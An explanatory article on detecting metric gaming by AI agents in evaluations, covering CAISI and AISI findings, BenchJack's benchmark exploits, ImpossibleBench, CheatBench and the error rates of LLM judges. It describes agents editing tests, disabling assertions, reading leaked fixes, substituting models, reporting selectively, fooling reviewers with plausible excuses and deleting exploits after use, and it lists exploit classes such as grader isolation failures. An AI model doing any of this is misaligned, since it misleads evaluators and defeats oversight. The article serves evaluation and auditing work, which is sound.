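# Detecting metric gaming in AI evaluations: recomputing scores, removing exploits and the limits of review

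## What gaming a metric means and what a check must establish

Developers, buyers and governments judge AI systems largely by evaluations, tests in which a system attempts a set of tasks and a scoring procedure turns the results into a score. Metric gaming means raising that score by exploiting how the test measures, without improving what the score is meant to measure. Researchers also call it reward hacking, specification gaming or cheating. It has become a practical problem since evaluators began testing agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent that can run code can often reach the files and programs that determine its score.

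Suppose that a company has a small language model that answers 40 of the 200 questions in an arithmetic test correctly, a score of 20 percent. The company gives an agent the model, one processor and ten hours, and asks for a better score. The agent returns a set of model files and reports 58 percent. Anyone who accepts that result accepts three separate claims:

- The number is correct. The returned model, run on the whole test under the agreed conditions, does score 58 percent.
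- The model earned the number in the intended way, by getting better at arithmetic, without leaked answers or a trick on the scoring program.
- The artifact (the thing that the agent submitted for scoring) is what the agent says it is: the company's own model after further training.

Any one of the three claims can be false while the other two are true. The agent may have trained the right model properly but tested it on only 50 questions, of which the model got 29 right, or 58 percent. On all 200 questions the model gets 82 right, so the true score is 41 percent. Or the agent may have trained the company's model on the test questions. A rerun then gives 58 percent again, but the model may be no better at sums it has not seen. Or the files may contain a stronger model that the agent downloaded. That model can do the arithmetic and its 58 percent is a true score, but the score is no evidence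 of what the agent can do with the company's model.

In a similar real test, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents had ten hours on one graphics processor to raise a small "base" model's score on a chosen benchmark. A base model has not had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The rules forbade training on test data, changing the evaluation software and using a different model. Agents broke each of these rules at some point in the project.

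### The objects in an evaluation

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that a research community takes to represent a task or capability and uses to compare models. In the invented case, the benchmark is the 200 questions and the rule that the score is the percentage of correct answers. The questions are the test set, which developers keep out of the training data so that a model cannot score well by memorizing the answers.

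The grader is whatever turns an answer or artifact into a score. Here it is a program that compares answers with a key; elsewhere it may be a suite of software tests, a language model with a marking scheme, or a person. The harness is the software around the model during the test, which supplies its prompts and tools, manages its context (the text the model has in view) and connects it to the grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, separates the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and collects the grades, from the agent harness, which enables a model to act as an agent. A fault in either harness can distort a score.

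The baseline is the score from which an improvement is measured, and the choice of baseline can change how large the improvement looks. In PostTrainBench, the untrained base models had a weighted average of 7.5 percent without worked examples in the prompt, and 18.1 percent when the prompt included a few and left out the usual chat formatting. The best agent's models reached 23.2 percent, which is about three times the lower baseline but only about five percentage points above the higher one.

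A run record is the log of an agent's messages, tool calls and outputs during one attempt. Anthropic calls it a transcript, trace or trajectory. The record may not match the outcome. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that writes at the end of its run that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

### CAISI's definition and the kinds of gaming

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported on CAISI's search of its own run records. They write that a model cheats when it exploits "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation" and solves the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide cheating into solution contamination and grader gaming.

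In solution contamination, the agent uses information that reveals the solution and that it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, asks agents to fix old bugs in open-source software. The maintainers fixed those bugs long ago, so the answers are online, and CAISI found OpenAI's o3 model downloading a newer version of the software and reading the fix. In the realistic setting, a programmer may search the web but cannot look up a fix that nobody has written yet. The test environment can also contain the solution. CAISI discovered that it had left the solution to one hacking challenge in a configuration file, and that agents had found it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes the whole class as "obtaining the answer instead of deriving it".

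CAISI distinguishes solution contamination from training-data contamination, in which a model's training data already included benchmark material. The invented case involves both because it has two models. If the agent trains the small model on the test questions, the small model has training-data contamination, and the agent, whose task was to produce a better model, has committed solution contamination.

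Grader gaming means satisfying or altering the grader without meeting the purpose of the task. In one case CAISI recorded, an assertion, a line that stops the program when some condition fails, was failing because of overlapping entries. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the assertion without fixing the overlap, and the tests passed. On another benchmark, an agent had to demonstrate a particular security flaw by making a server unresponsive. GPT-4o instead sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding, and received credit. The highest rate of successful cheating of either class that CAISI confirmed on any one benchmark was 4.8 percent of run records, which it calls a lower bound. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) later attributed 37.1 percent of all passes on a set of hacking tasks to cheating.

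It matters to an auditor whether an agent altered the grader or used a trick to satisfy an intact one, because rescoring with a clean copy of the grader exposes only the alteration. An agent in an early version of PostTrainBench rewrote part of the evaluation software to inflate its scores. A clean copy of the software immediately exposes this kind of tampering because the score changes, whereas the score stays the same if the agent tricked an intact grader.

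CAISI's classes describe how an agent gets the grader to pass a task. Two more kinds of gaming concern what the agent submits and how it describes the result. Artifact substitution means submitting a different kind of thing from what the task called for. In PostTrainBench, one agent submitted a ready-made model instead of one it had trained. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives an example outside model training, in which an agent uses image generation to fake a 3D rendering. The picture may look right to a client who never asks for the 3D model behind it.

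Selective reporting means presenting a favourable part of the results as the whole. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, set agents to improve published scientific models and found severe gaming in 5 of 12 pilot tasks. One form of gaming was to evaluate on an easy subset of the test set and report that score as the headline result. The audit rubric in *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, lists two similar behaviours: reporting only some random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run) and replacing an average with a maximum. If five training runs in the invented case score 38, 40, 41, 43 and 48 percent, their average is 42. An agent that reports 48 as its typical result is making a false claim, even though the score itself is real.

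### Error, flawed tests, luck and unexpected methods

Some results that look like gaming have another explanation, and honest error is the hardest to distinguish from gaming. BFCL, a benchmark of how well models call software functions, has a subset on the data-sharing site Hugging Face that is labelled "train" but contains the evaluation questions. In PostTrainBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on that subset. Rank and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but they also write that the agent often failed to recognise what the subset was. A hurried graduate student could have made the same mistake. The ResearchGym rubric addresses this difficulty with graded verdicts. A modified grading script or an invented result makes a run "suspicious", while an unclear method or a training figure reported as a test result sends the run to further review.

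A flawed test can give a wrong score to an agent that exploits nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a sound test. Under task validity, an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability in question; under outcome validity, the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent has solved the task. Together they form a chain:

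capability ⇔ task success ⇔ positive grade

Some of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader counted an empty response to these tasks as success, so an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

Flaws can also lower scores. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95 percent. Flaws can exaggerate progress too. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that happened to limit the size of its database queries, which let it avoid a defect in the harness. Much of its apparent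 improvement disappeared once an engineer repaired the defect.

Luck can affect a score through the choice of questions and through the training itself. A model that scores 58 percent on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Luck in the questions cannot explain a rise from 20 to 58 percent, but it could easily explain a rise from 55 to 58. Variation between training runs can be far larger. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9 percent on BFCL with a standard deviation of 17.8 points across runs, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8 percent with a standard deviation of 50.8 points. A reader can learn very little from a single run by such an agent. If someone makes many runs and reports only the best, the problem is selective reporting rather than luck alone.

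A method can be legitimate even if the test's designers did not foresee it. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking test. The grader failed it, but according to Anthropic, its solution served the customer better than the expected answer would have. Optimising the metric directly can also be legitimate. In Zhong and colleagues' main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the error of a power-grid model by 64.4 percent, partly by adding a version of the evaluation metric to the quantity the model minimises in training. The improvement appeared on test data the agent could not see, so the metric reflected a real gain.

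The same act can be legitimate in one setting and cheating in another. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, a benchmark of cheating in agents, note that looking up an existing proof is fine when answering an ordinary request but is cheating in an interview that tests the candidate's own ability. They also distinguish finding a clue from using it, so an agent that comes across the location of an answer file while exploring its workspace has done nothing wrong until it tries to open the file. An auditor therefore has to work out what the test permitted from its instructions or evident purpose.

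### Why an auditor need not prove intent

Whether a model has gamed a metric depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. NIST's *Background*, the page that introduces CAISI's findings, gives two reasons. If an agent solves tasks by an unintended route, its score may not predict how well it works outside the test, whatever the agent understood about the rules. Comparisons between models also become unfair, because they penalise the models that kept to the purpose of the task.

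Intent is very hard to establish. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models asked about their own attempts to cheat described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Often their written reasoning did not discuss the act. In one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted about two and a half hours in that it must not use a certain paid service to generate training data, then used it at about hour seven. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the model's context by then. The score has the same defect whether the model disobeyed or forgot.

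An agent's intent and its failed attempts to cheat both bear on how far to trust it with other work. AISI defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, taken to reach the goal by a shortcut, so an agent that tries a forbidden route and fails has still cheated. CAISI saw many such attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, agents edited the test files, but the scoring system restores the originals before grading. These edits are evidence about the agents, but they did not raise the scores, so an audit of the scores can simply record them.

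### Which check addresses which claim

Recomputing a score with code, data or hardware that the submitter did not control tests whether the score is correct. This catches selective reporting and altered graders, but it misses a model that has memorised the answers. A de-gaming ablation tests whether the model earned the score in the intended way. The auditor removes a suspected exploit, measures again and compares the results. To find suspected exploits, auditors search the benchmark for weak points and the run records for signs that an agent used them. An artifact check tests whether the submission is the kind of thing the submitter says it is.

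A score can pass all of these and still come from a metric that lacks what psychologists call construct validity, which means that the test measures the quality people take it to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives the example of mathematical ability, which can't be measured directly, so someone must first define it for a given purpose and then show that the questions fit the definition. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for such evidence and found that about half of the articles discussed their benchmark's validity and nearly all had at least one weakness.

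In the main experiment of Zhong and colleagues, the agents had no access to the test data, a separate agent computed the scores, and the auditors flagged no run. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the best published results by 10.4 percent on average. Almost all of the gains across the agents came from familiar engineering, such as tuning learning rates and trying larger models, and very little came from insight into the science. The improvement is real for a laboratory that wants a better model of a power grid, but it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of research ability, and recomputing the scores would not reveal that mistake.

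## Finding suspected exploits in the benchmark and in run records

To tell whether an agent earned its score, an auditor needs a list of suspected exploit vectors, the specific ways the agent could have raised the score without doing the task. The benchmark's files and settings show which exploits were possible, and the run records show which ones an agent used. These two sources can lead to very different findings. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, obtained nearly full marks on SWE-bench Verified without fixing a single bug, whereas CAISI had found successful cheating in only about three in every thousand of its own run records on that benchmark.

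### Testing the benchmark before trusting a score

The easiest test is to submit an empty answer or an unchanged program. If it earns credit, the grader is rewarding something other than the task. This test would have exposed the τ-bench grader that accepted empty responses. In the invented case of the arithmetic model, the unchanged submission is the company's original model, which should score 20 percent again. If it scores 35 percent, part of the agent's apparent improvement comes from the testing conditions.

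A known correct solution is also worth submitting, because a sound grader has to accept it. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark of coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, used both kinds of submission to find faulty tests. The researchers had a language model alter the software tests in SWE-bench to contradict the task description, then ran the altered tests on the original fix and on an empty patch, which changes nothing in the code. Both should have failed, but at least one passed in 8.8 percent of the alterations of one type and 3.4 percent of the other, and the researchers removed those tasks.

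The auditor then lists everything the agent can read or change during a run. The agent with the arithmetic model has to read training questions and write model files. It does not need to read the 200 test questions or change the scoring program, so the auditor marks any such access as a suspected exploit. Less obvious items to list include leftover logs, open internet access, and the history of a code repository, which may contain later versions of the program. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench. The model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the repository's history.

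An inventory shows where a benchmark might be weak. To find out whether those weaknesses can be exploited for points, evaluators appoint an adversary who tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the work.

### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues presented BenchJack, a system that directs an AI coding agent to attack a benchmark in three stages. The agent first sets up the benchmark and maps the places where the grader handles anything that a tested model controls. It then searches for known classes of flaw, with the help of conventional code-scanning tools, and records the location and severity of each. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and improves it to gain credit on as many tasks as possible.

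The exploit must start the benchmark the official way, use a default or minimal agent, and rely only on information and actions available to a model during a real test. BenchJack targets the benchmark's own reported score because, as Wang and colleagues observe, scores are easier to verify than claimed flaws.

The search follows eight classes of flaw, which the researchers drew from past incidents:

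- Isolation failure: the agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading.
- Answers shipped with the test: the agent can reach the reference solution, either on disk or by downloading it.
- Remote code execution: the grader runs or interprets material that the agent controls, even if the two are on separate machines.
- Prompt injection: text in a submission can sway an LLM judge, a large language model that marks the work.
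- Weak string matching: the right keywords earn credit whether or not the answer is right.
- Gaps in evaluation logic: the grader checks for some property that is easier to produce than a solution.
- Trust in untrusted output: the grader relies on test results or other signals that the agent can influence.
- Excessive permissions: the agent has powers that the task does not require, such as full control of its test machine.

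Wang and colleagues also turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for people who build benchmarks.

BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks in the study. On nine, the exploit earned credit for at least 90 percent of the tasks without solving any. The exception was AgentBench, a collection of dissimilar tasks, where the exploit worked on one whole subset but not the rest.

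| Benchmark | Field | Tasks | Flaws behind the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 500 | Trust in untrusted output |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 731 | Isolation failure; trust in untrusted output |
| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 17 | Isolation failure; trust in untrusted output |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering | 75 | Answers shipped with the test; gaps in evaluation logic |
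| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 88 | Isolation failure |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 89 | Isolation failure |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 369 | Trust in untrusted output |
| WebArena | Web navigation | 812 | Answers shipped with the test; weak string matching |
| NetArena | Network navigation | 5,030 | Remote code execution |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 903 | Remote code execution |

SWE-bench Verified shows how a partial defence can fail. The scoring system restores the official test files before grading, but it leaves other files the agent has added and accepts test results produced in the agent's environment. One added file of nine lines was enough for every test to be recorded as a pass.

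BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws. Most of them affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of risk. Isolation failures, for instance, were less common than gaps in evaluation logic but tended to expose every task. An auditor should start with the flaws that affect the most tasks.

These results show what an attacker can do after studying a benchmark's source code, but a model under test may know much less. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate audit of 1,968 tasks in five benchmarks, in which 16 percent of the tasks were hackable from the task description alone. The two figures come from different sets of benchmarks and are not directly comparable, but the attacker's knowledge probably explains much of the difference.

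Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the benchmarks. A second coding agent patched the flaws, and BenchJack attacked again. After one round, almost all of the original exploits no longer worked. But new exploits often replaced them, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds, the share was below 10 percent on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

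SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained easy to exploit after their patches. When an agent and its grader share an environment, patching individual holes does not separate them, so the designers have to rebuild that part of the benchmark. Even the two zeros show only that one attacker ran out of exploits, and the same coding product, Claude Code, was used for both the attacks and the repairs.

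### How CAISI reads run records

An open route is only a suspect until a run record shows that an agent took it. CAISI had far too many records for people to read, and spot checks easily miss rare behaviour, so it had language models read them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* set out the method, which comes to roughly this sequence:

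1. Write a rubric for the particular benchmark. It lists the known ways to cheat, with examples of what counts and what does not, and has an "other" category for surprises.
2. Give a reviewer model the rubric and the complete run record, together with the score that the run received and the intended solution.
3. Make the first pass overzealous. The reviewer might flag every internet search, for example, or every successful solution that differs from the expected one. People can discard false alarms later, but they never see a case that the reviewer failed to flag.
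4. Have people read the flagged records, correct the rubric and save their verdicts, which then serve to test later versions of the system.
5. Have several models review each record with the improved rubric. Each model names the type of cheating, gives its confidence from 1 to 10, explains its reasons and lists the relevant messages. It also marks whether the cheating led directly to a successful solution.
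6. Average the confidence scores. CAISI reported detections with an average of 5 or more.
7. Have a person confirm each case of successful cheating before publication.

If three reviewers give a record confidences of 8, 6 and 2, the average is 5.3 and the detection stands. If they give 9, 3 and 2, the average is 4.7 and the detection is dropped, even though one reviewer was nearly certain. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's occasional error, but it can also discard a correct detection made by only one reviewer. CAISI used such disagreements while developing the rubric because they tended to reveal unclear rules.

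The background information in step 2 made a large difference, because reviewer models struggled to tell from the record alone whether a run had succeeded. On hacking challenges, where the agent has to find a secret string that may be hidden in many different places, they flagged legitimate solutions as cheating until CAISI gave them the official write-ups. The reviewers also raised fewer false alarms after CAISI rewrote unclear prompts for the tested models. For example, the old prompt for CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities, had forbidden looking up "any additional information" about the flaw, although CAISI had no objection to agents downloading the program's source code.

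On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, CAISI found that the agent cheated by looking up the answer online and succeeded in 0.3 percent of run records. On SWE-bench Verified, it found successes from looking up later versions of the code in 0.1 percent of run records and from grader gaming in 0.2 percent. All of these figures are lower bounds, as is the 4.8 percent on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench.

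Averages over several models hide how unevenly the cases were distributed among them. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had one run by each of five models on 498 tasks. All five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini, so the rate was 1 percent for that model and zero for the other four. Both code lookups came from o3. On CVE-Bench, by contrast, several models found ways around the same few tasks. When several models get around the same task, this suggests that the task is defective, and the auditor can repair or drop it. Cases concentrated in one model cast doubt on that model's score.

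### Why published rates of cheating disagree

Rates from different audits often measure different things. CAISI's 0.3 percent is a share of all its run records. Kouremetis cites an April 2026 audit of Cybench that counted only successful runs and found that 16 of 464, or 3.4 percent, were gamed. If a model passes one run in ten, successful cheating will be ten times as common among its passes as among all its runs. The models in the two audits also differed.

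A broader definition of cheating raises the figure further. Kouremetis also counts failed attempts and probing of the test infrastructure, and treats a web search as cheating if the query names the challenge or the competition it came from. AISI's rates on cyber tests, which also include attempts, ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Attempts can vastly outnumber successes. In one of CAISI's comparisons, all 14 models tried at least once to guess a secret string on Cybench, and none guessed correctly. To correct a score, an auditor needs to know what share of passes came from successful cheating.

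### Passes that agents did not earn

Luo and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, began from the passes. They examined 3,810 runs with full credit from 29 cohorts, each cohort being one model on one benchmark. A pass is "unearned" if the solution does not reflect the capability that the task was meant to test, and the "integrity gap" is the share of passes that are unearned:

integrity gap = unearned passes / all passes

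Some unearned passes are also violations, the study's term for confirmed gaming. A violation requires evidence of a concrete mechanism, a knowing choice by the agent, and relevance to the grade. In one violation, an agent downloaded the original project's version of the software test file it was supposed to write. In another, the agent knew the first six characters of the correct answer and made up an input to its calculation that produced a matching result. A third agent wrote seven working tests in a new file when the marking scheme required an existing one. The grader should have noticed the wrong file, and the pass was unearned but not a violation.

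This definition of a violation is narrower than CAISI's definition of cheating, which doesn't depend on what the model knew. An auditor who only wants to correct a score can use the whole integrity gap. The narrower category helps an auditor decide what to repair, because violations require closing off a route and the other unearned passes require a better grader.

The labels came from an automated process. A program scanned each run record for signs such as commands that read the repository's history, contact with outside websites, and files the grader depended on. A language model then read the record and labelled the pass, treating it as legitimate unless it found evidence otherwise. A second model argued against the label, looking for violations in passes the first model had accepted and testing the evidence against those the first model had rejected. If the two disagreed, another model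 decided. Disagreements changed the result in 7.9 percent of cases.

The table gives the integrity gap as a percentage of tasks, not of individual runs. It covers tasks that the compared models from one developer had all passed, with a smaller set for some of the newest models.

| Benchmark | Anthropic models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V1.0 | Opus 4.7: 24.5; Fable 5: 73.5; Fable 5.1: 11.1 | GPT-5.1 Codex: 29.8; GPT-5.6 Sol: 70.2; GPT-6 Astra: 4.2 |
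| MCP Atlas (tool use) | Opus 4.8: 3.4; Fable 5: 3.7; Fable 5.1: 2.4 | GPT-5.4: 2.7; GPT-5.5: 5.4; GPT-6 Astra: 0.5 |
| SWE Atlas TW (writing tests) | Opus 4.8: 4.0; Fable 5: 14.0; Fable 5.1: 2.0 | GPT-5.5: 0; GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.5; GPT-6 Astra: 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Opus 4.8: 3.0; Opus 5: 4.5; Fable 5: 3.0; Fable 5.1: 6.0 | GPT-5.5: 2.6; GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.8; GPT-6 Astra: 0 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5: 47.6; Fable 5.1: 19.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.5; GPT-6 Astra: 4.2 |

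The same gap can have different causes. On SWE-bench Pro, all of Fable 5's unearned passes were violations, whereas GPT-5.1 Codex had violations on 2 of 104 tasks and unearned passes without violations on 29. Some figures are based on few tasks. Fable 5's 47.6 percent on Agents' Last Exam is 10 of 21 tasks, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 28 to 68 percent.

Luo and colleagues warn against reading the sharp fall in violations on SWE-bench Pro between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as an improvement in the model's honesty. A model that stops exploiting a task may simply fail it, which removes the task from the count. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the shared tasks than Fable 5, and 12 of those 13 had been violations by Fable 5. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, violations still fell from 66.7 to 11.1 percent, so this effect explains only a small part of the change. But the researchers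 had not equalised access to the internet or to the repositories' history, and a change in either could have contributed. Most of the violations that disappeared had involved the repositories' history.

There is little evidence that the automated labels are right. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs. They agreed on whether a pass was legitimate or unearned in 34 cases (87 percent), but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25. Kappa was low because one answer was much more common than the other, so two people labelling at random in the same proportions as the researchers would have agreed about 83 percent of the time. With three labels (legitimate, unearned and violation), the researchers agreed in 31 cases, and kappa was 0.54. In every disagreement, the same researcher gave the harsher label.

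The automated process matched the human verdict in all 31 cases where the human reviewers agreed. That is encouraging, but zero errors in 31 cases is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 11 percent. The comparison also left out the eight runs on which the reviewers disagreed, which were presumably the hardest, so it would not have revealed a systematic bias towards leniency or severity on borderline cases.

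The study's attempts at repair suggest that each entry in the list of suspects should name the protected information and every way to reach it that the auditor can find, not just the command that one agent used. On a robot-modelling task in Agents' Last Exam, three models had downloaded the same reference description from three different places, so blocking any one address would have achieved little. On a SWE-bench Pro task, an early repair removed a protected file from the repository's history but left a readable copy elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts read it.

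### Planted answers as detectors

An auditor who controls the test environment can make cheating easier to recognise by planting an answer that honest work never requires. CheatBench, the benchmark by Phan and colleagues, uses this method in most of its ten categories. In one task, an agent has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken. The image's metadata mentions a file that contains the coordinates, and trying to read that file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails. The judge can then look for one defined action instead of assessing the agent's whole approach.

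A model's actions are also better evidence than its explanations. In a CheatBench task on protein design, Claude Opus 5 went looking for a colleague's submitted work after seven of its own designs were rejected. It wrote that using this work would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look, but it opened the file with its next command. A reviewer who relied on the model's written reasoning would have cleared the run.

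Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7, but a single model's rate could vary widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra never cheated in the drawing competition but always cheated on laborious calculations that it was supposed to do without code.

CheatBench scores published at different times, or even in different tables of the same paper, can differ for reasons unrelated to any change in a model's conduct. The headline score averages all ten categories, including sycophancy, which Phan and colleagues measure by how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards the user's opinion. Their comparison of harnesses leaves sycophancy out. This omission explains most of the apparent progress from Grok 4.6, which has 86.4 percent in that comparison, to Grok 4.7, which has 77.9 percent in the headline ranking. Without sycophancy, Grok 4.7 also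 comes to about 85 percent.

The harness can matter far more. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 percent of cases with its developer's own harness and in 96.6 percent with a general-purpose one. Version numbers are also easy to confuse: Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.8 percent over nine categories, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11.2 percent over ten. A quoted rate therefore needs the model version, the harness and the number of categories. The percentages IT Brew printed, from 11 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 for Grok, are ten-category scores for particular versions in particular harnesses.

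A low rate is also ambiguous, because an agent cannot open a planted file that it never finds. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and used those they found less often. Reports of such tests should therefore give the number of runs in which the agent found the clue. Phan and colleagues stress that a low rate shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. An auditor also cannot add planted files to finished runs, so run records remain the main evidence for checking an existing score.

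### How much cheating an LLM judge misses

Measuring how often a judge misses cheating requires runs in which it is certain whether the agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* provides such runs by making tests contradict the task description. For example, if the description implies that a function should return 2 but the altered test requires 3, an agent can pass only by violating the description. Agents are instructed to follow the description and to stop if a test is wrong. GPT-5 still passed 54 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in which an added test contradicted an existing one.

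*ImpossibleBench* used these passes to test two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. On 193 passes from LiveCodeBench, whose tasks are short programming problems, the judges caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating. On 2,371 passes from SWE-bench, whose tasks are more realistic and may involve several files in a large program, Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 percent and Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent.

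In one of the missed cases, a plausible excuse misled the judge. The task was to replace outdated setting names in a database connection with new ones. The altered test required the outdated setting to take precedence if both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. The judge accepted the argument, noting that the code supported both names, but did not compare the result with the task, which was to stop using the old names.

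Both judges date from 2025, and newer models may well do better. Agents have improved too, so the percentages don't predict how well a current judge would do against a current agent. The difference between simple and complex tasks is more likely to last. An auditor should therefore test a judge on the kind of task under audit, since a good result on short problems can badly overstate its performance on long ones.

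Some cheating may be invisible in any single run record. Wang and colleagues cite research that found reviewers can detect certain failures only by comparing many records. They also mention that Anthropic documented a model deleting its exploit after using it. AISI can currently detect cheating with both manual review and LLM monitoring, but CyberScoop reports that AISI has warned future models may be better at hiding what they do.

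### How many of the flags are false

A judge that catches nearly every gamed run can still be wrong about most of the runs it flags. Suppose an auditor has records of 1,000 runs, and agents gamed 30 of them, or 3 percent. The judge catches 98 percent of gamed runs (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones (its false-positive rate). It will flag about 29 of the 30 gamed runs and about 49 of the 970 honest ones, so only about 38 percent of its 78 flags will be right.

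In general, if p is the share of gamed runs, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

With the same judge, the result depends heavily on how common gaming is:

| Gamed runs per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 50 | 6% |
| 30 | 29 | 49 | 38% |
| 300 | 294 | 35 | 89% |

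The top row corresponds to the rate CAISI found on Cybench and shows why human confirmation was necessary there. On a benchmark where agents game a third of their passes, the same flags would be fairly reliable without human confirmation.

An auditor should therefore never publish the share of flagged runs as the rate of gaming. In the example the judge flags 7.8 percent of the runs, more than twice the true 3 percent. If r is the share of flagged runs, the auditor can correct for the judge's errors:

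estimated share of gamed runs = (r − f) / (s − f)

Here the corrected estimate is (0.078 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05), or 3 percent. When gaming is rare, this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If the auditor assumes a rate of 7 percent when the true rate is 5 percent, the estimate falls to 0.9 percent.

The false-positive rate is hard to measure because doing so requires runs that are known to be honest. *ImpossibleBench* also applied its judges to passes on ordinary coding tasks, but most of the flagged runs that the researchers read contained real cheating. The flag rate on ordinary tasks therefore gives only an upper limit for the false-positive rate, and a better estimate requires people to label a sample of runs from the benchmark being checked.

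A second judge can remove many of the false flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 29 of the correct flags and only 2 or 3 of the false ones, so 92 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. Real judges are unlikely to be this independent. Several models with similar training might all accept the backward-compatibility excuse, for example. Human review of all 78 flags is usually affordable and is a better check, though human reviewers also make mistakes.

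None of this recovers the gamed runs that the judge never flagged. At a sensitivity of 98 percent, the judge misses less than one gamed run in the example. At 50 percent, about what Sonnet 4 managed on complex tasks, it misses 15, scattered among some 940 unflagged records. A person who reads 100 of those records at random has about a four in five chance of finding at least one gamed run. A single find shows that the judge has a blind spot, and the auditor can then add the missed exploit to the rubric and run the review again.

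## Recomputing the reported number independently

Run records show how an agent worked, but not whether its reported score is correct. To check the score, an auditor has to recompute it independently of the submitter, which is possible even if nobody kept the run records. What this can reveal depends on how much of the submitter's process the auditor replaces, and replacing more of it takes more resources.

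### Four levels of independence

From cheapest to most expensive, an auditor can:

- rerun the script, which means running the submitter's own scoring script on the submitted files;
- rescore the outputs, by marking the submitter's saved answers with a separate grader;
- regenerate the outputs, by running the submitted artifact on the test again and marking the new answers with a separate grader;
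- rebuild the artifact from the submitted code and data, then test the result.

In the earlier invented example of the arithmetic model, the agent reported 58 percent, and its script marks a file of saved answers. The table lists six ways the 58 percent could be misleading. "Caught" means the recomputation exposes the problem, and "repeated" means it gives 58 percent again.

| What went wrong | Rerun script | Rescore outputs | Regenerate outputs | Rebuild artifact |
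|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script printed 41 percent and the agent reported 58 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The script marks only 50 of the 200 questions | Repeated | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The agent loosened the script's marking rule | Repeated | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The agent corrected the saved answers by hand | Repeated | Repeated | Caught | Caught |
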